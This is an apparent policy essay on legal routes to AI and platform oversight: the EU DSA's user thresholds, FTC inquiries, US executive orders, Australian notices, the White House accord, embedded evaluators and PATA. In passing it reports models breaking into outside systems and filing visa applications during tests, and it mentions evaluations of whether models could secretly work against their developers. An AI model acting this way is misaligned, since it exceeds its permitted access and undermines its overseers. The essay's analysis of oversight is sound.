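
### Applying the definition to other AI systems

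After ChatGPT, the easiest service to designate would be another assistant with web search. If it has 45 million users in the EU, its maker would struggle to distinguish it from ChatGPT, and the law firm commentary on Mondaq warns that providers of similar assistants should expect designation.

Without web search, the same assistant answers from patterns it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse would still call it a search engine, because its training data covered much of the internet, people use it to answer the same questions, and some research suggests that models retrieve certain facts in a way that resembles looking them up. They warn that excluding it would put form ahead of substance. But Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, which this assistant doesn't perform, so it couldn't find a page published yesterday. Article 3(q), which defines the users who count towards the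 threshold, also refers to information that the service has "indexed", or catalogued for retrieval. Recital 119 of the AI Act doesn't support their view either, because the chatbot it describes performs a web search first. The designation of ChatGPT therefore offers little support for designating a chatbot that never searches the web.

If a developer sells its model only through an API, the model is even further from the strict tier. When another company builds a search product on it, that company runs the search engine and has the users. The model might answer questions for 100 million Europeans through fifty apps with two million users each, and none of the apps would come close to the threshold. The developer would probably stay outside the strict tier, even though its model reached more than twice the required number of people.

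A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's instructions, often looks up documentation on the web. The Commission's description of ChatGPT, a system that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", would fit many such agents, although people use them to build software and the searching is incidental. An agent sold to programmers would also be unlikely to attract 45 million monthly users in the EU. If OpenAI offers the agent inside ChatGPT, the Commission could try to treat it as a related system, but would have to show some connection with the service it designated.

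A model that a company uses only internally has no public users and is not a service offered to Europeans, so platform law could apply to it only in two indirect ways. If OpenAI wants to put a new model into ChatGPT and the change is likely to have a critical impact on the listed risks, it must assess those risks before launch. The Commission could also argue that an internal model is a related system if it checks ChatGPT's answers or generates training data for ChatGPT. Neither would cover a model that spends months doing AI research or maintaining the company's own infrastructure, which is the kind of use that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose.

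### AI models inside designated platforms

A platform that is already in the strict tier must assess risks from its own design, which includes any chatbot built into it, so nobody has to decide whether the chatbot is a search engine. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites, but said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into a social network, "as Grok is".

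On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, and X's recommendation software, after concerns about child safety. PPC Land's end-of-August review of enforcement lists the opening of the case but no findings. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu 19 months after opening proceedings against it, and at that pace a decision on Grok would come around August 2027.

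The case shows that the Commission is willing to use the DSA against a generative AI feature without designating the feature separately. It is not yet clear what X must do differently or how far into Grok's development the Commission will look.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, are another example. On September 4, 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted-researcher access to study whether these summaries take readers away from news sites. But twelve days later, Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference that no Coordinator had yet approved a request for non-public data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026). AlgorithmWatch may have applied for the data but not yet received it.

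This route also leaves gaps. The platform's duties cover what the model does on the platform, but not what the same model does for a bank or a drug company. If a platform licenses its model from another developer, the platform would owe the duties while the developer held the training data and most of the test results.

### Counting the users

For services near the threshold, the method of counting users can decide whether the strict rules apply. The DSA lets the Commission prescribe a method, but the Commission has not done so. On October 14, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled on the resulting confusion in *Technius v Commission* (The Legal 500, *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act*, 2026).

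In 2023, Technius, which runs the adult streaming site Stripchat, reported about 31 million average monthly users in the EU. It took its total visitors, removed duplicates where one person used several devices, and then cut the result by 49% to exclude people who viewed a single page and left. The Commission rejected the 49% cut because the count of unique visitors already excluded most of those people. Without the cut, the total was about 62 million, and the Commission designated the site.

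The court upheld the decision. It held that the Commission may reject a company's figures if it gives sufficient reasons, and doesn't have to do the analysis the company left out. Technius had produced a revised figure of about 37 million in August 2024, but the court judged the designation on the data available when the Commission made it. The court also found that the law was certain enough to apply without an official method. Technius can still appeal on points of law. The Commission had ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, so Stripchat had already left the strict tier when the court ruled.

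With AI assistants, it is unclear who counts as a search user. ChatGPT can search without being asked to, so people may use search without choosing to. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since the search function is available to them all, while OpenAI counts only those who use search. ChatGPT exceeds the threshold either way, with 159.1 million search users. But the method would matter for an assistant with 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 40 million trigger a search. Its maker could report 40 million and stay out of the strict tier, while the Commission could insist on 60 million and designate it. *Technius* would help the Commission reject a figure it could show to be unreliable, but that case concerned which visits to a single service count, not which functions of an AI assistant belong to a search engine.

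### Capable models with few users

Even a perfect user count would be a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer might sell 200 companies a model that finds security flaws in banking software. One malicious customer could do serious damage, but 200 customers is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* describes the Commission as letting "risk and reach" guide its scrutiny, but under the DSA the Commission cannot put a service with too few users in the strict tier, however dangerous the service is.

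Defenders of the threshold can answer that many of the harms the DSA addresses grow with the number of users. Wrong voting information matters more when it reaches 100 million people than when it reaches 10,000. *Searching for Answers* also cites estimates that complying with the strict tier costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year, which few small companies could pay. A threshold based on user numbers limits these costs to companies that are already large.

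They can also point out that developers often put their best models into popular products eventually. Once a model is inside ChatGPT, the related-systems argument gives the Commission a reason to examine it, and OpenAI may have to assess it before launch. These checks help with the risks to ChatGPT's users, but they come late for risks that arise while the developer is testing the model, using it internally or selling it to a few customers. A company that never puts the model into a mass-market product would not face these duties.

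The best reply is that the DSA can be useful for chatbots without covering every dangerous model. The EU also has the AI Act, whose duties for the most capable models do not depend on having 45 million users. This is a good defence of the ChatGPT designation, but it implies that platform law cannot oversee frontier AI on its own. A country that copied only the DSA would have no equivalent rules for a powerful model with 200 customers.

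## The case for using other powers governments already have

Congress has not passed a platform transparency law, so researchers in the United States have no federal right to data from Meta or OpenAI. But governments had ways to get information from companies long before social media existed. A consumer-protection agency can order a company to answer questions, a president can use powers over strategic industries, and any government can attach conditions to what it buys. Supporters of this approach argue that officials can use these powers on AI developers without waiting for a new law.

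None of these powers depends on how many users a service has, so they can cover capable models that fall outside the DSA's strict tier. Some can also apply to a model before its release.

### Questions from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act lets the FTC order companies to answer specific questions in writing about their business, conduct and management, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. According to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026), a company can petition to limit or quash an order. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can sue and seek penalties.

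The power to demand written answers is useful because it can reach information a company has not yet recorded. In the EU, platforms dispute whether a figure they have never calculated counts as "data". The FTC can order a company to explain how it tests a product, even if no one there has written the explanation down before.

The answers go to the agency. It can publish a report on what it learned, but the FTC Act bars it from revealing trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

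In December 2020, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It asked how they collected and used personal data, chose advertisements and affected children. Its staff report, published in September 2024, found that the companies gathered huge amounts of data, some of it about people who did not use their services, and that many did too little to protect children and teenagers. By then Twitter had become X under a new owner, so the report partly described companies that no longer worked the same way.

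In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots, which talk to users like a friend or confidant. The questions cover how the companies test for harm before and after release, approve the chatbots' characters, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots (FTC, 2025). The 2020 orders were mainly about personal data and advertising, so the newer ones come closer to what a safety researcher would ask. But they concentrate on children and teenagers, and they don't cover whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

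The FTC does not appear to have published its findings on chatbots yet. If this study takes as long as the one on social media, the report will come out in the middle of 2029, and today's chatbots may have been replaced long before then. Meanwhile, a lawyer filed a freedom-of-information request in January 2026 for the agency's internal assessments of chatbot harm to children and its communications with AI companies, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. His firm had represented a mother who sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide.

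These studies can go faster. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight firms that claimed to use consumer data to set individual prices, and staff published summaries of the results in 2025. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), the agency's new leadership later complained that the study had covered only consultancies and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". In October 2026 the FTC sent new orders to nine companies that set prices themselves, with 45 days to answer. The new leaders had a political reason to criticise their predecessors, but the complaint is plausible, and even officials with good legal powers will not learn much if they question the wrong companies.

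An FTC study also depends on who runs the agency. The commissioners vote to start one, and their successors can abandon it or leave the answers unused. By April 2026 only two of the five seats were filled, because President Trump had fired both Democrats and a Republican had left for another job. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

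### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

Within months, Ferguson's agency was investigating the largest AI developers anyway. Several companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside websites or computer systems during tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

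On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas and help it gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). As of early November, the agency had not taken legal action against either company or given a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

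The FTC's demands could cover incident logs and test records, but its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. A chatbot that harms a child easily falls within that authority. A model used only by the developer's own engineers has no consumers, so the FTC would need another link to them, such as a public safety promise that the company's records contradict. The FTC's interest in marketing material would suit such a case.

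The documents stay with investigators unless the FTC sues or settles, and the agency can close the inquiry without explaining much to the public. But the companies have to take the inquiry seriously. Anthropic warned investors that it could lead to significant costs and changes in how the company designs its models.

States have consumer-protection laws too. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about ChatGPT's safety. If the case proceeds, the states can ask for internal documents as evidence, much as American school districts obtained Meta's research on people who stopped using Facebook.

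### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct parts of the economy for national defence, for instance by making companies prioritise military contracts. In October 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the Commerce Department. They had to report on training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of safety tests. According to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules*, the reporting requirement also covered large computing clusters capable of training such models.

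A developer that trained a large enough model had to report on it even if the model had no customers, and the government would receive the test results before the public could use the model.

The Commerce Department began collecting the reports around January 2024. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and a department spokesperson would not name the companies that had to report, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Outsiders therefore could not tell which developers were reporting or what they reported. It was reasonable to keep secret the details of how a model might help make a weapon, but it is harder to see why the list of companies had to be secret.

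President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending a reporting duty that had lasted about a year. No court had struck it down, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress to revoke the order. A future president could issue a similar order if Congress keeps the 1950 act in force, but a later president could revoke that one too.

The Trump administration has since used other national security powers on AI companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models with strong hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The order covered access to models, not information about them, but it also shows how quickly an administration can impose and drop a restriction.

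The administration also began asking for incident reports after Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates AI policy, told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately and fix the causes. The group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. Some state frontier AI laws do contain enforceable reporting duties. A company that ignored the White House might lose its favour, but it is unclear which federal law the company would break.

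### Australia's notices to chatbot companies

Australia has obtained and published answers much faster. Under the Online Safety Act, its online safety regulator, eSafety, can send companies notices requiring them to report on how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, and it may publish summaries of the responses. A company that doesn't respond risks a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*.

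On October 16, 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* says the companies had to explain in detail how they had protected children from July to September that year.

eSafety published its report in March 2026, about five months after it sent the notices. It concluded that the services were failing to protect children from sexually explicit content and were not doing enough to stop users from generating child abuse material. Most did not refer users to support services when conversations turned to suicide or self-harm.

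Some of the services also changed. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists improvements at Character.AI, including age checks, limits on open-ended conversations with companions and software that analyses users' emotions. The notice may not have caused all of these changes, because Character Technologies was also facing lawsuits in the United States and had received the FTC's order a month earlier. But a company that knows a regulator will soon publish its answers has an obvious reason to improve them.

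The FTC and eSafety, the Australian regulator, asked companies about similar products within five weeks of each other, and both asked Character Technologies. eSafety finished sooner, probably helped by having a short list of companies, one reporting period and a set of expectations to compare the answers with. It also named the companies it criticised, so parents could act on the findings.

An Australian notice is harder to undo than an American executive order because the power to issue it comes from an act of parliament. The government could still weaken its expectations, and the regulator could stop sending notices. The larger limit is that the notices concern how services keep users safe online, so they would be an awkward way to ask whether a developer's internal model had tried to disable its monitoring software. The public also gets only the regulator's summary of what companies reported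 about themselves, not data that a researcher could analyse.

### Conditions in government contracts

A government can also require companies to disclose information as a condition of buying from them. It can do this under its ordinary power to decide what it buys and on what terms, but the requirement binds only companies that want to sell to it. The information goes to the government as the buyer, and the duty to disclose usually ends with the contract.

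The United States has used this power, though mainly for a different purpose. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that language models sold to federal agencies must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A company could show compliance by disclosing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results, but the order told officials to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. In December 2025, the White House budget office followed up by telling agencies to obtain basic documentation and acceptable-use policies from suppliers.

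An agency could use the same method to ask for incident reports or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The method would work best on developers that depend on government sales. A company with many private customers could refuse the terms, and the agency might still buy its model if it was much better than the others.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

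The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, should check that this monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord therefore produces information that outsiders lack, since it covers training and internal controls as well as finished products. But the audit goes to the company's own board, and none of these commitments requires the company to publish it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could pass their audits with very different safeguards, and the public would have no way to compare them.

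Two months later, on December 3, administration officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to hire its auditor and form its internal team by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty, and any of the six can leave the accord at any time.

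### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise, to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same one for his company. An evaluator who can watch training and talk to engineers may notice a problem that would never appear in a test of the finished model.

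Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, showed how easily such an arrangement can compromise an evaluator's independence. Accenture would do the work through its AI business, Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant other business with the laboratories they assess.

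Publication was also in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as of October 5, both laboratories were still seeking strict control over publications. The laboratories worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

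Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on October 15, were much better. Six METR employees now have desks at the company and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or, in general, the architecture of the models. They can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can tell the public if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Evaluators new to Anthropic get weaker terms: the company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve their reports.

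OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that access based on "what each evaluation needs"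 falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

These arrangements have opened records that no government has yet made public. But they exist because two companies agreed to them, and other companies have no duty to do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators lack common rules and must deal with the power of the companies they assess. Evaluators that want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

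### Acting before a legislature does

Unlike the DSA, none of these routes lets vetted researchers choose what to investigate. The FTC's staff chose the questions for chatbot companies, and OpenAI and Apollo agreed on the claims that Apollo would test. A scientist who suspects a harm that officials and evaluators haven't thought of can write to them but can't make anyone hand over data.

Critics can also fairly say that many of these routes are slow, secret or easy to reverse, though not all of them have every fault. The FTC's social media study was very slow, but Australia published its findings sooner than a researcher might receive data under the DSA. The Defense Production Act route was the most secret, while METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly open. The most serious problem is how easily these routes can be reversed. Biden's reporting duty ended with one signature, whereas a legislature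 can repeal a law only after a public debate and a vote.

Defenders can reply that waiting for a new law may mean years without any information, as PATA's slow progress in Congress suggests. The FTC's orders to seven chatbot companies needed three votes at the agency and no new law. National Law Review notes that 6(b) studies typically lead to reports, which then lead to investigations and lawsuits. A legislature could also use the reports to decide what a permanent law should require.

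This argument supports starting with existing powers, but not relying on them alone. The White House accord mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump presented it as a way for companies to police themselves. A voluntary scheme could reduce the pressure for legislation while disclosing little to the public. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei, whose company already hosts evaluators, asked Congress on November 30 to require them at AI companies. He has a commercial reason to want a legal requirement, since it would also bind his competitors, but it would mean that evaluators no longer depended on a company's goodwill for access.

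## The case for a federal regulator and research access in the United States

Several members of Congress want a firmer basis for oversight than executive orders and voluntary agreements. Some of their bills would create a federal regulator for digital companies, with its own experts and the power to write rules. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would instead work through existing agencies and give researchers a legal right to access platform data.

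### The argument for a new agency

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2022 and reintroduced it a year later with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont. They argued mainly that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. A law that lists the features of today's apps may be out of date before a court first applies it, but an agency with a general mandate can revise its rules as products change.

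The sponsors of these bills don't want AI companies to go as long without oversight as social media companies have, and Congress's record supports them. Congress still hasn't passed PATA five years after its first draft, and in that time ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users.

They also argue that existing agencies lack expert staff. The FTC enforces and administers some 80 statutes, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Its staff deal with mergers, misleading adverts and funeral homes' price lists. A specialised agency could hire engineers and data scientists and keep them on the same subject for years. Such specialists might have noticed that the FTC was sending the questions for its first study of personalised pricing to the wrong companies.

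Senator Chris Coons, PATA's lead sponsor, puts more weight on who holds the information. In September 2025, responding to new whistleblower claims about Meta, he described a "huge imbalance in power" between platforms, which have all the data, and families and policymakers, who have none (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Even with good engineers, a regulator without data would depend on what the companies chose to tell it.

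The argument about speed is weaker in the short term. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, but its detailed rules for vetted researchers came into force three years later. A new American agency would therefore do little about AI models released in its first year or two. Its advantage would come later, when it could update rules without needing a new law from Congress.

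### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Bennet's bill would create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The commission could write rules, hold hearings, investigate and fine companies, and support research. A "Code Council" of technical experts, platform representatives, and people from universities and public-interest groups would propose technical standards and codes of conduct, and the commissioners would decide whether to adopt them.

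The strictest duties would fall on platforms that the commission designated as "systemically important". The commission would consider whether a platform is open to the public, has significant engagement among its users, operates nationwide and has significant economic, social or political effects across the country. To judge those effects, it could look at the platform's market power, its daily users, its influence over the spread of news, how much small businesses depend on it, and how badly someone would suffer if the platform shut them out. The test has no fixed user threshold like the DSA's 45 million.

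The commission could require these platforms to have their algorithms audited and to publish assessments of the risks their services create. Large platforms in the EU already have similar duties, but the DSA itself sets out who must do what and how often. Bennet's bill would leave more of this to the commissioners.

The 2022 version of the Digital Platform Commission Act defined a platform as an intermediary between people, or between people and businesses. A chatbot writes its own answers, so there would have been the same dispute as in Europe over whether the definition covers it. In 2023, Bennet and Welch expanded the definition to include companies that offer content generated mainly by algorithms, which would cover ChatGPT without anyone having to show that it is a search engine.

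ChatGPT would probably meet the test for systemic importance too, because so many people use it and they often ask it about the news. But the test works best for consumer products. A model that finds security flaws for 200 banks is not open to the public, and one that a developer uses only internally doesn't offer anyone content. The commission would have more discretion than the European Commission has under its user threshold, but it would still struggle to apply the test to either model.

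### Two alternative designs

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. They pointed out that Congress had created expert agencies for earlier industries, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission for the railways in 1887 and the Federal Communications Commission for radio in 1934. Their bill would set up a five-member commission and require the largest platforms to get a licence from it, which the commission could revoke for repeated serious misconduct.

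Losing a licence is a much stronger threat than a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business. The threat may be too strong to use often, because closing a service with 100 million American users would punish those users as well as the company. The bill also covers competition, privacy and foreign ownership, so research access is only a small part of it.

Representative Lori Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, introduced in February 2022, would instead set up a bureau inside the FTC. Hers is the closest of these bills to the DSA. Large platforms would have to assess and reduce the risks of their services and undergo independent audits, while the bureau would help approved researchers get data. The bureau could begin work sooner than a new commission because the FTC already has investigators and legal powers, but it would compete with the FTC's other work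 for money and the commissioners' attention.

| Bill | Structure | Coverage | Main powers | Research access | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (Bennet 2022; Bennet and Welch 2023) | New five-member commission | Digital platforms, with extra duties for "systemically important" ones; the 2023 version adds content generated by algorithms | Rules, investigations, fines, audits, risk assessments | Commission may support research and would settle the details | Referred to a Senate committee in May 2023; lapsed in January 2025 |
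| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren and Graham 2023) | New five-member commission | Digital platforms, with licences for the largest | Licensing, rules on competition and privacy, fines | Not a main feature | Referred to a Senate committee in July 2023; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (Trahan 2022) | Bureau inside the FTC | Large services that host users' content | Risk assessments, audits, FTC enforcement | Bureau would approve researchers and arrange access | Referred to a House committee in February 2022; lapsed in January 2023 |
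| PATA (Coons and Cassidy 2025) | Programme run by the National Science Foundation and the FTC | Social platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Access for approved projects, public disclosures, FTC enforcement | Main purpose of the bill | Referred to a Senate committee on December 1, 2025 |

### How PATA developed

PATA's sponsors have revised it several times. An early draft would have covered platforms with 25 million monthly users and created a transparency office in the FTC, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Chris Coons. The first bill they formally introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), raised the threshold to 50 million and replaced the office with a joint programme of the FTC and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research.

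The 2023 version gave the NSF the lead, with the FTC as its partner. It also dropped a section that would have amended the Communications Decency Act, the law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* described the changes as minor.

Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025 (U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025) and announced it the following month. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* describes much the same structure as the 2023 bill and lists Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, as a cosponsor since January 8, 2026.

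### One request under PATA

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) sets out the procedure in detail. Suppose a team at an American university wants to know, as the German team did, how often a video app shows self-harm content to children. The app has more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, so the bill would cover it.

The team would first need its university's ethics board to approve the project or confirm that it needs no approval. It would then apply to the NSF, which would judge the project's scientific merit. The project would have to be noncommercial, serve the public interest and study "activity on a platform". Unlike under the DSA, it wouldn't have to concern a systemic risk, so a linguist tracking slang on TikTok might succeed.

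Under PATA, researchers must belong to an American university or nonprofit organisation and can't be affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. This would exclude journalists at commercial newspapers and the German team, although an American team can apply under the DSA.

After consulting the FTC, the NSF would decide which data the team needs. The request must be feasible for the platform, proportionate to the project and not unduly burdensome, and the team must have no other way to get the data. The 2023 bill excludes private messages between users, biometric information and precise location data, and PolicyRisk lists the same exclusions for S. 3292. The team could ask what the app's feed showed to children, but it couldn't ask for private messages in which teenagers sent each other the worst videos.

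The FTC would then review the project for privacy and security risks. It could require the platform to encrypt the data or remove identifying details, and require the researchers to work in a secure environment that records every keystroke. The platform could comment on these safeguards. It could also appeal against the project on the grounds that it can't provide the data, that access would create serious weaknesses in its security or users' privacy, or that the safeguards are not good enough.

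The bill does not make trade secrets a separate ground for appeal, which helps researchers because a company couldn't delay access by claiming that everything is confidential. Instead, the FTC would check the team's analysis before publication to make sure it exposed no trade secrets or personal information. The drawback for researchers is that a government agency would have to clear their findings, and the bill sets no deadline for it to do so. The bill also sets no deadline for the NSF to decide on an application, whereas Ireland's Coordinator normally has 80 working days.

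Once access began, the platform could cut the researchers off only if it reasonably believed they were breaking the safeguards. It would have to tell the FTC, which would review the decision. If the platform withheld data it was required to share, the researchers or their university could sue in federal court or ask the FTC to act. The FTC could treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek penalties. Researchers who mishandled the data could face civil or criminal liability.

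The 2023 text also includes some safeguards against the programme becoming a form of surveillance. No government body could seek the data from the researchers, and platforms would have to tell users what kinds of information they were sharing. If a platform followed the rules, nobody could sue it merely for handing over the data.

Other scientists could check the results more easily than in the EU. The FTC may order a team to delete its data at the end of a project, but it must let the team keep enough information for other researchers to repeat the work. Those researchers would still need approval from the NSF and the FTC.

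### Information for the public

PATA would also require platforms to publish information for anyone to use. Under the 2023 text, the FTC would have a year to write the rules. Platforms would maintain a searchable collection of public posts that at least 10,000 people had seen or that came from accounts with at least 25,000 followers or monthly viewers. Where practicable, the collection would be less than 24 hours out of date.

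Platforms would also release representative samples of public posts, including one weighted by how often people saw each post. A simple random sample would consist mostly of posts that hardly anyone read. In a weighted sample, a video with ten million views would be a million times more likely to appear than one with ten. Researchers could use the weighted sample to estimate what share of the content people see is false or about self-harm, without asking for anyone's viewing history.

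The advertising library would keep each advert for a year after it last appeared, and show who paid for it, whom the advertiser targeted and how many people it reached. Platforms would also report how often people viewed posts that broke the rules, as well as how many of those posts they removed. A company could remove many posts and still do a poor job if many people had already seen them.

At least twice a year, platforms would have to explain what their recommendation software is designed to achieve and which signals it uses. They would also have to list the measures they use to judge new features and decide employees' pay. Readers could then see if a company that says it cares about teenagers' wellbeing pays managers for increasing the time people spend on the app.

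Another rule would require "data dictionaries" that describe a platform's significant datasets, much like the DSA's data catalogues. The FTC could withhold details from any of these publications to protect privacy, trade secrets or the platform's security.

### The safe harbour

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has campaigned since 2018 for a safe harbour to protect people who collect public data themselves. In *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, it argues that researchers and journalists still work under the threat of serious legal liability.

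The safe harbour in the 2023 bill would block civil claims and criminal charges against people who collect certain information to inform the public about matters of public concern. They could copy what a platform displays, open research accounts or use data that consenting users donate. They would have to protect users' privacy, take care not to mislead people and avoid putting a heavy load on the platform's systems. Journalists would qualify, so a commercial newsroom could use the safe harbour even though it couldn't apply to the NSF.

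In 2025 Coons drafted a narrower safe harbour as a U.S. Senate amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. It would stop platforms, but not others, from suing researchers. It would also establish that collecting data in the permitted ways does not by itself count as unauthorised access, the concept on which American anti-hacking laws depend. A useful added provision would let researchers open accounts designed to see what a platform recommends to minors.

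PolicyRisk describes the safe harbour in S. 3292 as protection from lawsuits by platforms, with exclusions for genetic data, obscene images and intimate images that the researcher knows someone shared without consent. The 2025 amendment has the same exclusions and the 2023 bill doesn't, so the sponsors seem to have moved towards a narrower safe harbour. The narrower version would still remove the threat researchers face most often, a lawsuit from the company they are studying.

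### Whether a chatbot company would qualify as a platform

PATA's supporters present it as a social media bill, and its definition of a platform reflects this. Under the 2023 text, a company must meet all of these conditions:

- it falls under the FTC's general authority over businesses;
- it lets people open accounts so they can create, share and view content that users generate;
- it lets users generate content that other users can view;
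- its service is primarily a way for people to interact with other users' content and for the company to show them adverts;
- it has at least 50 million monthly users in the United States in most months of the past year.

OpenAI clearly meets the first condition, since the FTC is already investigating it. It almost certainly has enough American users. It could also meet the third, because people can publish custom versions of ChatGPT for others to use. The second is less certain, since people mainly open accounts to talk to the model.

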